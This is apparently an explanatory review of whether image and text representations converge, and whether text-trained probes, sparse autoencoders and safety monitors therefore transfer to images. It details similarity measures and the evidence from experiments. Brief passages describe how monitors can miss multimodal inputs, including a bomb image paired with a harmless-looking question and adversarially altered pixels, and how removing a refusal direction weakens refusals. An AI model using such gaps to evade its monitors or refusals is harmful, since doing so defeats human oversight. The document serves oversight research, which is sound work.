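# Does the convergence of image and text representations help oversight across modalities?

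## Representations, modalities and oversight tools

Representational convergence is the claim that separately trained neural networks represent the same things in increasingly similar ways as they get larger, train on more data and become more capable. The strongest version of the claim includes networks trained on different modalities, meaning kinds of input such as text, images, audio or video. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that image models and language models are converging towards a shared statistical model of the world.

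Researchers have built tools for looking inside language models, partly in the hope of catching dangerous behaviour early, and most of these tools were developed on text. If a picture of a bomb and the word "bomb" produce matching patterns inside a model, a detector trained on the word might also detect the picture, which would save researchers from building a second detector for images.

### What a representation is

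Huh and colleagues define a representation as a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \mathbb{R}^n$ that assigns each input a vector, which is a list of $n$ numbers. People also use the word for the vector itself. A large model computes many vectors for a single input, because it processes the input through a series of layers and each layer produces a new vector.

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. The layers then revise these vectors. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between token positions, and a small network called an MLP, which transforms each position on its own. Each layer adds its output to what came in and leaves the old content in place, which is why, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains, people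 call the running sequence of vectors the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the step for layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention has added its share. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) So the stream at layer 12 is the starting vectors plus everything that the first 12 layers added. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. "The representation of this sentence at layer 12" is therefore a row of vectors, one per token. Researchers who want a single vector for the sentence usually average the row or take the last entry.

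An image encoder does much the same with pixels. The usual kind, the vision transformer, cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector and passes the vectors through its layers. It outputs one vector per patch and, in many designs, one more that represents the whole image. An encoder's output vectors are also called embeddings.

The individual numbers in these vectors are hard to interpret. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews early attempts to read networks neuron by neuron, which were complicated by neurons that respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is that a model packs more concepts into a vector than the vector has dimensions, so concepts have to share neurons. Researchers therefore look for directions in the vector space rather than single neurons. If a concept corresponds to a direction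 $\phi$, then the product $\phi^\top h(x)$ measures how strongly the concept is present in input $x$. Most of the tools below rely on this "linear representation hypothesis", which Barez and colleagues treat as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

### Three arrangements of image and text models

Discussions of convergence tend to conflate three arrangements that differ in how much training has already aligned image and text representations.

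The cleanest case is a pair of models trained separately, one only on images and the other only on text. Their vectors can't be compared directly because the models share no representation space, and even the vector lengths may differ, with 1,024 numbers in one and 4,096 in the other. Researchers can still compare which items each model places close together, provided the items exist as both images and text. Huh and colleagues ran Wikipedia images through an image model and their captions through a language model, then checked whether images that lie close together in the first have captions that lie close together in the second. Any match between these patterns arises without anyone having trained the models to produce it.

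Contrastive training aims to make image and text representations agree. The standard example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on images with captions. Training pulls each image's embedding towards that of its own caption and pushes it away from those of other captions. Both encoders map their inputs into one shared space, so anyone can directly measure how well a sentence fits a picture. This makes CLIP useful for searching and sorting images, but it is poor evidence that models converge on their own, because it was trained to produce this agreement. The match is also incomplete, since image and text embeddings occupy different regions of the shared space, a separation known as the modality gap.

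The third arrangement is the vision-language model, a language model that also takes images. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SEA*, a paper on safety training for such models, give the general recipe in one line:

$$y = \mathrm{LLM}(P(M(z)), x).$$

An encoder $M$ turns the image $z$ into vectors, and a projector $P$ converts those into visual tokens, which are vectors the language model can take as input. The language model processes the visual tokens together with the text $x$, in the same layers and the same residual stream, to produce the answer $y$.

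In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) connected CLIP's image encoder to Gemma-2-2b-it, a small language model from Google. They froze both models and trained only a linear map between them, first on 595,000 images with captions and then on 665,000 examples of instructions about images. Each picture enters the language model as 256 visual tokens, placed between the start-of-sequence marker and the words. Because the language model is frozen, tools that other people have already fitted to it still apply exactly. Many vision-language models lack this property because their developers also train the language model on images.

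The arrangements also share parts. The image encoders in Venhoff and colleagues' model and in LLaVA both come from contrastive pairs. LLaVA is a widely copied vision-language model that *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses as its standard example. If the visual tokens for a dog resemble the word "dog" inside such a model, the resemblance may come from convergence, CLIP's training on captions, the projector's training, or later training of the language model. Observing the resemblance is not enough to distinguish these causes.

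This matters because most of the evidence for convergence comes from pairs of separately trained models, while most oversight has to happen in vision-language models, since those are what people use. Van Duijn and colleagues count most frontier models as vision-language models, and *ContraSafe-VL* (2026), a dataset for safety training, is motivated by their growing use as general-purpose assistants.

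### Probes, dictionaries, steering vectors and monitors

Sharkey and colleagues list goals for the study of model internals, including monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition, changing how a model works inside, and predicting what it will do in untested situations. Four kinds of tool come up often.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's representations. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum and squeezes it into a probability:

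$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w^\top h + b).$$

To make a probe, a researcher collects requests, labels each as harmful or harmless, runs them through the model, saves the vector $h$ at a chosen layer, and fits the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ so that $p$ is high for the harmful ones. This doesn't change the model itself. Researchers first used probes to find out what information a layer holds. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, traces how they have since become safety monitors. Probes are appealing because they need little extra computation, since they work on vectors that the model has already computed. Their weakness, which Sharkey and colleagues stress, is that they pick up correlations. If the harmful requests in the training set are also the rude ones, the probe may learn to detect rudeness instead of harm.

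A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels to train. It is a second network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, $h \approx Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are directions and $z$ holds their strengths, nearly all of them zero. In the basic version, training minimises

$$\|h - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

averaged over vectors from a large body of data. The first term punishes bad reconstruction and the second punishes using many entries at once. The dictionary is several times larger than the number of dimensions in $h$, which gives concepts that shared neurons a chance to come apart. Labels come afterwards: a person or a language model inspects the inputs on which an entry is most active and describes what they have in common. If one entry turns out to stand for biological toxins, an overseer can check whether it is active in a given conversation.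 For a language model the "large body of data" is ordinarily text, so the dictionary records what the model does with text. Ready-made ones exist for several open language models, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope among them, and Venhoff and colleagues used Gemma Scope so as not to have to train their own.

Unlike probes and dictionaries, which only describe a model, steering vectors change it. The researcher picks a direction $v$ and adds a multiple of it to the representation $h$ while the model runs, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$. A common way to find $v$ is to average the model's vectors over each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract one average from the other. For example, subtracting the average for requests the model accepts from the average for requests it refuses gives the refusal direction. Adding this direction should make the model refuse more, and removing it should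 make the model refuse less.

A monitor checks a system while it is in use and raises a flag or blocks an answer. Barez and colleagues describe monitors that sit outside the model and filter its inputs and outputs, with methods that range from simple pattern matching to a second language model acting as judge. A probe that runs while the system is in use is also a monitor. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) recommends combining monitors, using a low-compute probe to screen all the traffic and a slower check that takes more compute for what the probe flags.

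A text-trained monitor is one whose labelled examples were all text, wherever in the system it operates. Its position matters a good deal when the input includes images. Lu and colleagues give the example of a user who sends a picture of a bomb with the question "how to make a product". A filter on the wording cannot detect the bomb, while a probe on the residual stream has access to the visual tokens that represent it but may not respond to them.

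### Why labelled text is cheaper

This would matter less if it were easy to build oversight tools for images from scratch. For text, a labelled example is a string with a label, and a language model can write thousands of such strings. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* trained its probes on synthetic data of this kind.

Images take more work, mainly because safety rarely depends on the image alone. *ContraSafe-VL* focuses on cases in which the same question is safe with one image and unsafe with another, so someone has to judge the question and image together. Lu and colleagues describe the same problem with training data. The instruction, response and image must all fit one another, and the data must be collected again for each new modality, such as electroencephalograms. Generated images can fill part of the gap, but Lu and colleagues point out that good generators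 do not exist for every kind of input.

*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) illustrates the work involved in building multimodal safety data. Its benchmark collects harmless-looking questions that become dangerous when paired with a picture. The researchers first thought up scenarios and searched the internet for matching images, but they found this hard and impossible to scale, so they used AI to help generate examples. Each pair then had to pass several checks. The text had to be safe by itself and could not give away what the picture showed, and the two together had to make the danger clear. People still screened and edited the results by hand. *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (2024) cites the cost of collecting multimodal data and the computing power needed to train on it as reasons to do a vision-language model's safety training on text alone.

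### The argument under test

Many people who work on AI safety hope that models' representations converge. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *an ontology of representations limits of universality*, describes a "pervasive optimism" that reality has natural categories, that every capable system must discover them, and that AI will therefore be easier to understand and align. Barez and colleagues make a more cautious, practical claim that if separately trained models converge on the same internal representations, methods developed on one may transfer more readily to others. The argument has three premises when applied to images and text.

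1. Image and text representations converge with scale.
2. What converges is the kind of sameness that the tools need.
3. The properties that overseers look for lie in the part that images and text share.

If all three hold, tools built on text will work on images. Each can fail while the other two stand.

Huh and colleagues argue that image and text representations are converging. They reason that a photograph and its caption are two projections of the same world, so models with enough capacity, trained on enough data and enough different tasks, should recover the same structure from either. Even if they are right about the trend, the representations in the models people use today may still be far from converged.

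The premise about the kind of sameness can fail because a detector may not transfer between models even when the distances within their representations match. For example, a two-dimensional language model might place "cat" at (1, 0) and "car" at (0, 1), while an image model places cats at (0, 1) and cars at (−1, 0). The second layout is the first rotated by 90 degrees, which leaves every distance unchanged, so a measure based on distances reports a perfect match. But a cat detector that reads the first coordinate gives 1 for the word "cat" and 0 for a picture of a cat. Somebody has to undo the rotation before the detector can work on images.

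*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures of how representations vary together cannot establish what a representation is about. If boats nearly always appear on water, a pattern that responds to both might stand for boats, for water, or for either. Two models could share that pattern and score as similar, and an overseer who labelled it "boat" could be wrong about both models.

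Huh and colleagues acknowledge that images and text do not share all their information. No description fully conveys what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and no picture easily conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Their mathematical argument holds strictly only when each modality preserves all the information about the underlying events. They suggest that otherwise the information the two inputs share limits how far their representations can align. Some of what overseers worry about may well depend on information that images and text do not share. For example, attackers can use a model's own gradients to alter the pixels of an image so that the model complies with a request it should refuse. A caption of the altered image would most likely omit the alteration, and a tool trained on text would not have been trained on anything like it.

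A probe built on text might work on a vision-language model's visual tokens even if separately trained image and language models had hardly converged at all. The projector in a vision-language model learns, from hundreds of thousands of examples, to convert images into a form that the language model can use, and that training alone might explain why the probe works.

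## Ways to measure whether two representations match

Separately trained image and language models share no representation space, so researchers compare the similarities within each model instead. They take $n$ images with captions, run the images through one model and the captions through the other, and record how similar each model makes every pair of items. Huh and colleagues measure similarity with the inner product, which gives each model a table known as its kernel:

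$$K_{\text{img}}(i,j)=\langle f_{\text{img}}(x_i),f_{\text{img}}(x_j)\rangle,\qquad K_{\text{text}}(i,j)=\langle f_{\text{text}}(y_i),f_{\text{text}}(y_j)\rangle,$$

where $x_i$ is an image and $y_i$ is its caption. Both tables have $n$ rows and $n$ columns, however long the vectors are. If pictures 3 and 8 both show bridges, entry (3, 8) should be high in the image table, and if the captions mention the bridges, it should be high in the text table as well.

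The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers wanted to compare brain regions with each other and with computer models. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, point out that comparing activity patterns directly would require knowing which part of one system corresponds to which part of the other, which is hard to establish. Comparing tables of distances avoids this problem because only the list of items has to match.

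However, a kernel contains no information about where the vectors point. The two layouts of "cat" and "car" in the earlier example differ by a rotation and have the same kernel, so any measure computed from kernels alone gives the same result for both.

To compare a language model with an image model, Huh and colleagues averaged the language model's vectors over the words of the caption and took the image model's whole-image vector. Using only the last word's vector showed no strong match. They rescaled the vectors to length 1, clipped extreme values, compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other, and reported the highest score.

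### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues' main measure is the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score. Write $N_k^{\text{img}}(i)$ for the $k$ items whose images lie closest to image $i$, and $N_k^{\text{text}}(i)$ for the $k$ items whose captions lie closest to caption $i$. The score is the average share of neighbours in common:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^{\text{img}}(i)\cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}.$$

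Suppose an item's three nearest neighbours are {2, 5, 7} in the image model and {2, 7, 9} in the language model. The two sets share items 2 and 7, so this item scores 2/3. The score for the pair of models is the average over all items.

The score depends on which items are in each neighbour set, not on their order within it. Rotating a representation or scaling it uniformly doesn't change these sets, and neither does any distortion that keeps each item's distances to the others in the same order. Other invertible linear maps can change the score, because stretching one axis a hundredfold, for example, may move an item's closest neighbour far away.

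Two unrelated models still share some neighbours by chance. Among $n$ items, each of an item's $k$ neighbours in one model has a probability of $k/(n-1)$ of being among its $k$ neighbours in the other, so the chance level is about $k/n$. This is roughly 0.01 in Huh and colleagues' experiment, which used $k=10$ and $n=1{,}024$.

What the score measures depends on the size of the collection. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about the closest 1%, while ten out of a million are the closest 0.001%. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a picture of a car. In a small collection, both models may pick the same neighbour because there are few other cars. In a large one, the image model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so their neighbours no longer match even though both choices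 are sensible.

The score can depend heavily on the size of the collection. Suppose two models agree perfectly on which items are cars but order the cars at random relative to each other. If a collection of 1,024 items contains 20 cars, each car has 19 possible car neighbours, and with $k=10$ the expected score for a car is 10/19, or 0.53. In a collection a thousand times larger, with 20,000 cars, the expected score drops to 10/19,999, or 0.0005. If $k$ grows in proportion, to 10,000, the score stays at about 0.5. So two models that agree only on categories can still score about 0.5, either at $k=10$ in a small collection or at a proportionally larger $k$ in a large one. The drop at fixed $k$ occurs because the models order the cars differently, since two identical representations would score 1 at any collection size.

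### Comparing whole tables

Linear CKA, short for centred kernel alignment, uses all the entries of the two kernels. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the image vectors and $Y$ the matrix whose rows are the caption vectors, with the average row subtracted from each. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, define

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

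where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The same number results from writing out the kernels $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$ as two long lists and taking the cosine of the angle between them. It runs from 0 to 1. Rotations, uniform scaling and shifts of the whole space don't affect it.

Kornblith and colleagues wanted linear CKA to change when an arbitrary invertible linear map is applied to a representation. Older measures, such as canonical correlation analysis, stay the same under every such map. This has some appeal, because a network can undo an invertible map in its next layer. But with 1,024 items and vectors of 4,096 numbers, some invertible linear map can turn almost any arrangement of the items into almost any other, so a measure unaffected by these maps would give every pair of models the same score. Kornblith and colleagues also trained ten copies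 of a small image network from different random starting points and tested how well each measure could be used to match corresponding layers. Linear CKA got 99.3% right, and the best variant of canonical correlation got 15.1%. On transformers the gap was much smaller, and all the measures did reasonably well.

CKA mostly reflects coarse structure, because it weights each direction in the data by how much the items vary along it. Say two models each spread their items along two directions, with a variance of 9 on the first (animals against vehicles) and 1 on the second (differences within those groups). If they agree perfectly on the first direction and not at all on the second, then

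$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{9\times 9+0}{9^2+1^2}=\frac{81}{82}\approx 0.99.$$

The score hardly changes even when all the finer detail of the two representations differs. Kornblith and colleagues saw something like this in real networks trained to sort pictures into ten classes. Near the output, two such networks shared a space of only about ten dimensions.

Huh and colleagues tried CKA before choosing a metric based on nearest neighbours. CKA showed only a very weak trend towards alignment, even among models of one modality. They argued that CKA is too strict for their purpose, since the exact similarity a model assigns to an orange and Bill Gates may not matter. That is a fair reason to compare neighbours instead, but the results then support only the claim that representations share neighbours, which is weaker than the claim that their whole geometry matches.

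Representational similarity analysis (RSA) also uses every pair of items but keeps only the order of the distances. Each model gets a table $D$ of pairwise distances, and

$$\mathrm{RSA}=\rho_S\big(\mathrm{vec}(D_{\text{img}}),\,\mathrm{vec}(D_{\text{text}})\big),$$

where $\mathrm{vec}$ lists each pair once and $\rho_S$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces the distances with their ranks before correlating them. For 1,024 items the lists have 523,776 entries. Kriegeskorte and Kievit recommend ranks when there is no reason to expect distances in one system to be proportional to distances in the other. RSA ignores rotations, uniform scaling and any distortion that preserves the order of all the distances, but an arbitrary linear map can change it.

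RSA depends on fine structure more than CKA does, because a small difference in distance counts whenever it changes the ranking. But RSA still combines distances within categories and distances between them in one score. In a collection with 1,000 categories of 50 images each, only about one pair in a thousand lies within a category, so the score mostly reflects how the models rank distances between items from different categories. Koepke and colleagues therefore also compute RSA separately inside each category, which isolates the fine structure.

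### Fitting a rotation

The orthogonal Procrustes fit looks for the rotation, possibly with a reflection, that brings one set of vectors as close as possible to the other:

$$d=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\|X-YQ\|_F.$$

The minimum has an exact solution, $Q=VU^\top$, where $U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $X^\top Y$. If one model's vectors have fewer dimensions, *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) suggests padding them with zeros or using principal component analysis to bring both sets to a common dimension. Rotations and reflections do not affect the fit, but shifts and uniform scaling do unless the researcher first centres both sets and rescales them to the same overall size.

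*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) turns the distance into a score, $1-d/\|Y\|_F$, which is 1 for a perfect fit and can fall below 0. The two models with variances of 9 and 1, which had a CKA of 0.99, score only 0.55 here. The unmatched direction counts for more because the fit weights each direction by its variance, while CKA weights it by the variance squared. Unlike the other three measures, which produce only a number, the Procrustes fit also produces the map $Q$, which can carry vectors from one model into the other.

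| Measure | What it compares | Distortions it ignores, besides rotation and uniform scaling | Structure it mostly reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual k-nearest-neighbour score | Sets of closest items | Any that keep every neighbour set | Coarse if $k/n$ is large, fine if it is small |
| Linear CKA | Centred kernels | Shifts | Coarse |
| RSA | Order of all distances | Any that keep this order | Both, with most pairs crossing categories |
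| Procrustes fit (after centring and rescaling) | Positions after the best rotation | Shifts | Both, weighted by variance |

### Kinds of sameness, from weak to strong

These measures can disagree about the same two models because they test for different kinds of similarity. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) formally orders these kinds by strength. One kind is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the stronger test also passes the weaker one. From weakest to strongest, two models might agree on broad categories, on nearest neighbours, on the order of all distances, or on the distances themselves.

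Models can share categories without sharing neighbours, as the two that agreed only on which items are cars show. They can also have the same neighbours but different distances. For example, four items could lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 3 and 7 in one model, and at 0, 1, 3 and 100 in another. The six distances between them have the same order in both models, so the neighbour score is 1 for every $k$ and RSA is also 1. CKA is 0.86, because the last item is much farther from the rest in the second model. Shi and colleagues prove that in larger collections this kind of distortion can push CKA close to zero while every item keeps the same neighbours.

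If two representations have exactly the same distances between items, they are also the same up to a rotation or reflection. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) shows that the Procrustes distance equals a distance between the two centred kernels, so if the kernels are identical, some rotation or reflection fits perfectly. For near matches, *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that an almost perfect CKA forces a small Procrustes error once the scales match. Even a CKA of 0.99 may not be close enough to perfect, as the pair with that CKA and a Procrustes score of 0.55 shows. Knowing that a suitable rotation exists also doesn't tell us which rotation it is.

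The strongest practical test is whether two representations have the same effect on outputs. The strict version requires the later layers of one model, or a probe fitted to it, to give the same results on the other model's vectors without adjustment. Matching distances don't guarantee this, because a rotation preserves distances but was enough to make the cat detector in the earlier example fail.

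Researchers usually test a looser kind of match with a method called stitching. They feed one model's vectors into the later layers of another through a small trained map and check how well the combined model performs. Representations can match in this sense even if their distances differ because, as Kornblith and colleagues explain, multiplying a network's vectors by an invertible matrix $A$ and the next layer's weights by $A^{-1}$ leaves its outputs unchanged. For example, stretching the cat direction tenfold and dividing the corresponding weight by ten would make the distances between vectors quite different without changing the model's behavior.

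So sameness of outputs doesn't fit neatly at the top of the order. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) shows that if two representations contain the same information about the input, they support every task that depends on the input equally well, given good enough output layers. But two representations can support the same task equally well without containing the same information. One image model might keep a car's colour and discard its number plate, while another keeps the plate and discards the colour, and both could identify the make equally well. The paper also shows that a good stitch in one direction is weak evidence of a match. A layer's input can always be stitched to its output, using the layer itself as the map, but stitching the output back to the input may be impossible if the layer has discarded information.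 A convincing test therefore needs a good stitch in both directions. Researchers should also report how flexible the connecting map was, because a more flexible map can make very different representations look equivalent.

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that the Procrustes distance, a geometric measure, between suitably normalised representations limits how much linear readouts from them can differ on average. The readouts can still differ greatly on a particular property.

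### What to compare a score with

A CKA of 0.5 sounds like substantial agreement, but whether it is depends on what unrelated models would score. For the neighbour measure, the chance level depends only on $k$ and $n$. For CKA it depends on the models. Shi and colleagues give the average CKA after random re-pairing as

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{img}}\,\mathrm{PR}_{\text{text}}}}{n-1},$$

where PR, the participation ratio, is roughly the number of directions along which a model's items vary appreciably. For 1,024 items and two sets of pure random noise with 4,096 numbers per vector, this works out at about 0.8. Trained models vary along far fewer directions than noise does, so their chance level is usually lower, but it can rise as models get wider. A plot of raw CKA against model size could then slope upwards even if the models were no more alike.

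Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance level by shuffling. They keep the images in order, assign the captions at random, recompute the score, and repeat this many times (200 in their simulations). From the real and shuffled scores together they take a threshold $\tau$ that at most 5% exceed, and define the calibrated score as

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

If the threshold is 0.80, a raw score of 0.85 becomes 0.25, and anything below 0.80 becomes 0.

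Reporting only the best pair of layers also inflates scores. Comparing 24 image layers with 32 language layers gives 768 chances for a high score by luck, and deeper models give more. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeat the whole search within each shuffle and compare the real maximum with the shuffled maxima. Shi and colleagues object that the resulting threshold tends to follow whichever layers have the highest chance level. If that level grows quickly with model size, the correction can reverse a real trend. They point to a debiased version of CKA whose average under shuffling is zero for every pair of layers. Tests on real models have to determine how much these choices affect the evidence on convergence.

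Shuffling tests whether the pairing of images with captions matters, but not whether training produced the match. An untrained network can place similar pictures near each other because their pixels are similar. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on two different image datasets had similar early layers, and that similarity was much lower when they compared these networks with untrained ones, so it is reasonable to credit training for the match. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) offers a further correction for comparisons between two image models, using regression to remove similarity that comes from the inputs. This is probably a smaller worry across modalities, because pixels and words have much less in common.

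A perfect score is an unrealistic standard, since even two good image models don't match exactly. Koepke and colleagues compared image models on the same pictures and found an RSA of about 0.95 within a family of models and 0.82 across two families. An image model and a language model with an RSA of 0.8 would agree about as well as two image models from different families. Beating chance is a much weaker standard. In a collection of a million items, a neighbour score of 0.01 at $k=10$ is a thousand times the chance level, but the two models still disagree about 99% of neighbours.

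## The case that image and text models converge as they grow

The idea that different networks learn similar representations is older than today's language models. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi stitched the early layers of one image network to the later layers of another, trained on different photographs, and the combined network still performed well. In 2024, Huh and colleagues collected results like this to support a bolder claim, that representations also converge across modalities. They named it after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only by the shadows it casts on a wall. In this analogy, images and captions are the shadows, and the "platonic representation" is a statistical model of the reality that produces them. Researchers still dispute the claim, and Koepke and colleagues found that the trend behind it does not carry over to newer models.

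### The experiments behind the hypothesis

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image models with each other. They ran 1,000 photographs of places through each model and computed the mutual k-nearest-neighbour score for every pair, with $k=10$. They also tested each model on 19 image classification tasks. Models that did well on many tasks had similar representations, while weak models differed from the strong ones and from each other.

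The similarity among the strongest models could come from similar training data as easily as from competence. Of the 78 models, 49 were small networks that each learned from a different image collection, and some of those collections were synthetic. The strongest models were probably large ones trained on broad sets of natural photographs.

The second experiment was the cross-modal comparison described earlier, on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The image models were vision transformers of several sizes, some trained on class labels, some on unlabelled images, and some (the CLIP models) on captions. Huh and colleagues ranked the language models by bits per byte of web text, a measure that is lower for models that predict text better.

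The neighbour score rose roughly linearly with language-modelling ability, and better image models also matched language models better. CLIP's image encoders scored highest, as expected from their training, and their scores fell after further training on image labels. The results for DINOv2, an image model from Meta, are stronger evidence of convergence because it learns from photographs without labels or captions, so nothing in its training pushes it towards language.

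Even the best score was low, at 0.16, which means that an item's ten nearest neighbours in the image model and its ten nearest in the language model had fewer than two in common on average. That is still about sixteen times the chance level. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap from perfect alignment is noise or a real difference between the models. They also found that the trend was clearest when they compared only small neighbourhoods and weakened as they included more distant items.

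Language models that matched DINOv2 more closely also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics. This adds little to the case for convergence, because a language model that predicts text well tends to do well on most tests, however closely it matches an image model.

In a more useful check, Huh and colleagues took images with very long descriptions, had a language model shorten the descriptions to various lengths, and recomputed the scores. Longer captions gave better matches. Some of the gap therefore comes from what captions leave out, though the experiment doesn't show how much would remain if a caption left out nothing.

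### Joining a frozen image encoder to a language model

Stitching can also test for shared structure across modalities. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) froze an image encoder and GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters trained only on text, and trained a linear map between them on captioned images. The map turns an image into visual tokens, and training adjusts it until GPT-J produces the right captions. If the two models organised concepts in unrelated ways, a linear map should not enable GPT-J to caption new images correctly.

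They compared three encoders that differed in how much language their training involved. CLIP was trained on full captions. NF-ResNet was trained on class labels, which carry some language because people chose the classes by name. BEIT was trained only to fill in hidden parts of images.

| Encoder | Language in its training | Caption score on COCO (CIDEr-D) | Captions naming the right animal | Questions answered correctly, after four examples |
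|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Captions | 54.9 | 59% | 40.3% |
| NF-ResNet | Class labels | 36.2 | 43% | 39.2% |
| BEIT | None | 22.3 | 13% | 31.7% |
| Untrained NF-ResNet | None | 4.8 | 0.4% | 37.4% |

BEIT is the important case because it was trained without text. The captions GPT-J wrote from BEIT's vectors were far better than those it wrote from an untrained encoder's, so a linear map did carry some of what BEIT had learned to GPT-J. But the captions named the right animal only 13% of the time, and GPT-J answered questions about images better with no image at all (37.0%) than with BEIT's vectors. When a BEIT caption named the wrong animal, that animal was about as close to the right one in a standard taxonomy as in CLIP's mistakes. BEIT's vectors gave GPT-J enough information to describe something small and furry, but often not enough to identify it as a squirrel.

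Merullo and colleagues then gave BEIT further training on image labels, and its caption score rose from 22.3 to 51.0. The network's design had not changed, so the labels must account for the improvement. Simple classifiers fitted directly to the original BEIT's vectors also did poorly on fine categories, so the linear map wasn't the only problem.

Huh and colleagues cite this work as evidence of convergence, and it is, at least for coarse structure. But BEIT's map has about 4 million adjustable weights, fitted on captions, and it may stretch some directions and shrink others. Its success shows that the two spaces match after such a map is fitted, which is a weaker result than a match after a rotation. The connection also works from text to images. *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs* (2023) trained linear layers that map a frozen language model's text embeddings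 into visual space, as well as layers that map images into text space.

### Three reasons to expect convergence

Huh and colleagues offer three explanations for the trend, and later work has tested parts of each.

One argument for convergence is that each new task rules out some representations, so fewer remain that suit a model trained on many tasks. For example, a model that only tells cats from dogs can discard colour, but it has to keep colour if it must also describe their coats. Predicting the next word of arbitrary text amounts to a great many tasks.

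Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested this in a small artificial setting built from a list of 5,075 real cities. Transformers saw code names for the cities and answers to geometric questions, such as the distance between two cities, but never the coordinates. Models trained on different single tasks arranged the cities quite differently. Park then trained models on two or three tasks each and compared only those with no task in common. Their average CKA was clearly higher than that of the single-task models, levelling off at about 0.85 in most of the layers he examined. Shared tasks can't explain this, and neither can poor training of the single-task models, which were also accurate. Park calls the evidence partial because every model had the same architecture. All the tasks also drew on the same coordinates in the same format, while image and text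 models get quite different inputs.

*Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) instead examined how similarity between models relates to overlap in their training data and tasks. Two models with different tasks might, for example, learn to recognise different things in the same picture, such as a digit and the shape beside it. Each kind of overlap was associated with greater similarity, and the two together had the strongest effect. Large models increasingly learn from much the same internet data, so some of the similarity between models of one modality may come from their shared training data.

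Another explanation concerns capacity. Suppose that one best representation exists. Small models can't express it, and each misses it in its own way, while large models can all get close. This requires that models which are nearly the best at their task also have nearly the same representation. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that they need not. They study models of the form

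$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(f(x)^\top g(y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(f(x)^\top g(y'))},$$

where $f(x)$ is the representation of the input and $g(y)$ is a vector for each possible output. Ordinary language models and image classifiers both fit this form. If two such models assign exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors span the whole space, then an invertible linear map carries one model's representations onto the other's. Nielsen and colleagues show that this guarantee disappears as soon as the probabilities are only almost the same. For any tolerance, however small, they can construct two models whose probabilities differ by less than that tolerance and whose representations no linear map can match.

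The construction makes both models almost certain of their top answer. Their second choices then hardly affect their probabilities, so one model can place dogs beside wolves while the other places them beside trucks. Some real image classifiers also performed about equally well with quite different representations. However, wider networks had more similar representations in Nielsen and colleagues' synthetic experiments. So greater capacity may well help representations converge, but a near-optimal loss doesn't guarantee that they will. Even if the two models' probabilities matched exactly, their representations would only be guaranteed to match up to an invertible linear map, which can change which items are nearest neighbours.

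The remaining explanation is a bias towards simplicity. Huh and colleagues argue that training favours simple solutions, and does so more strongly in larger networks. This would explain why large networks could become more alike even though they can fit the same data in many more ways than small ones. Nielsen and colleagues' result on wide networks is consistent with this idea but doesn't test it directly.

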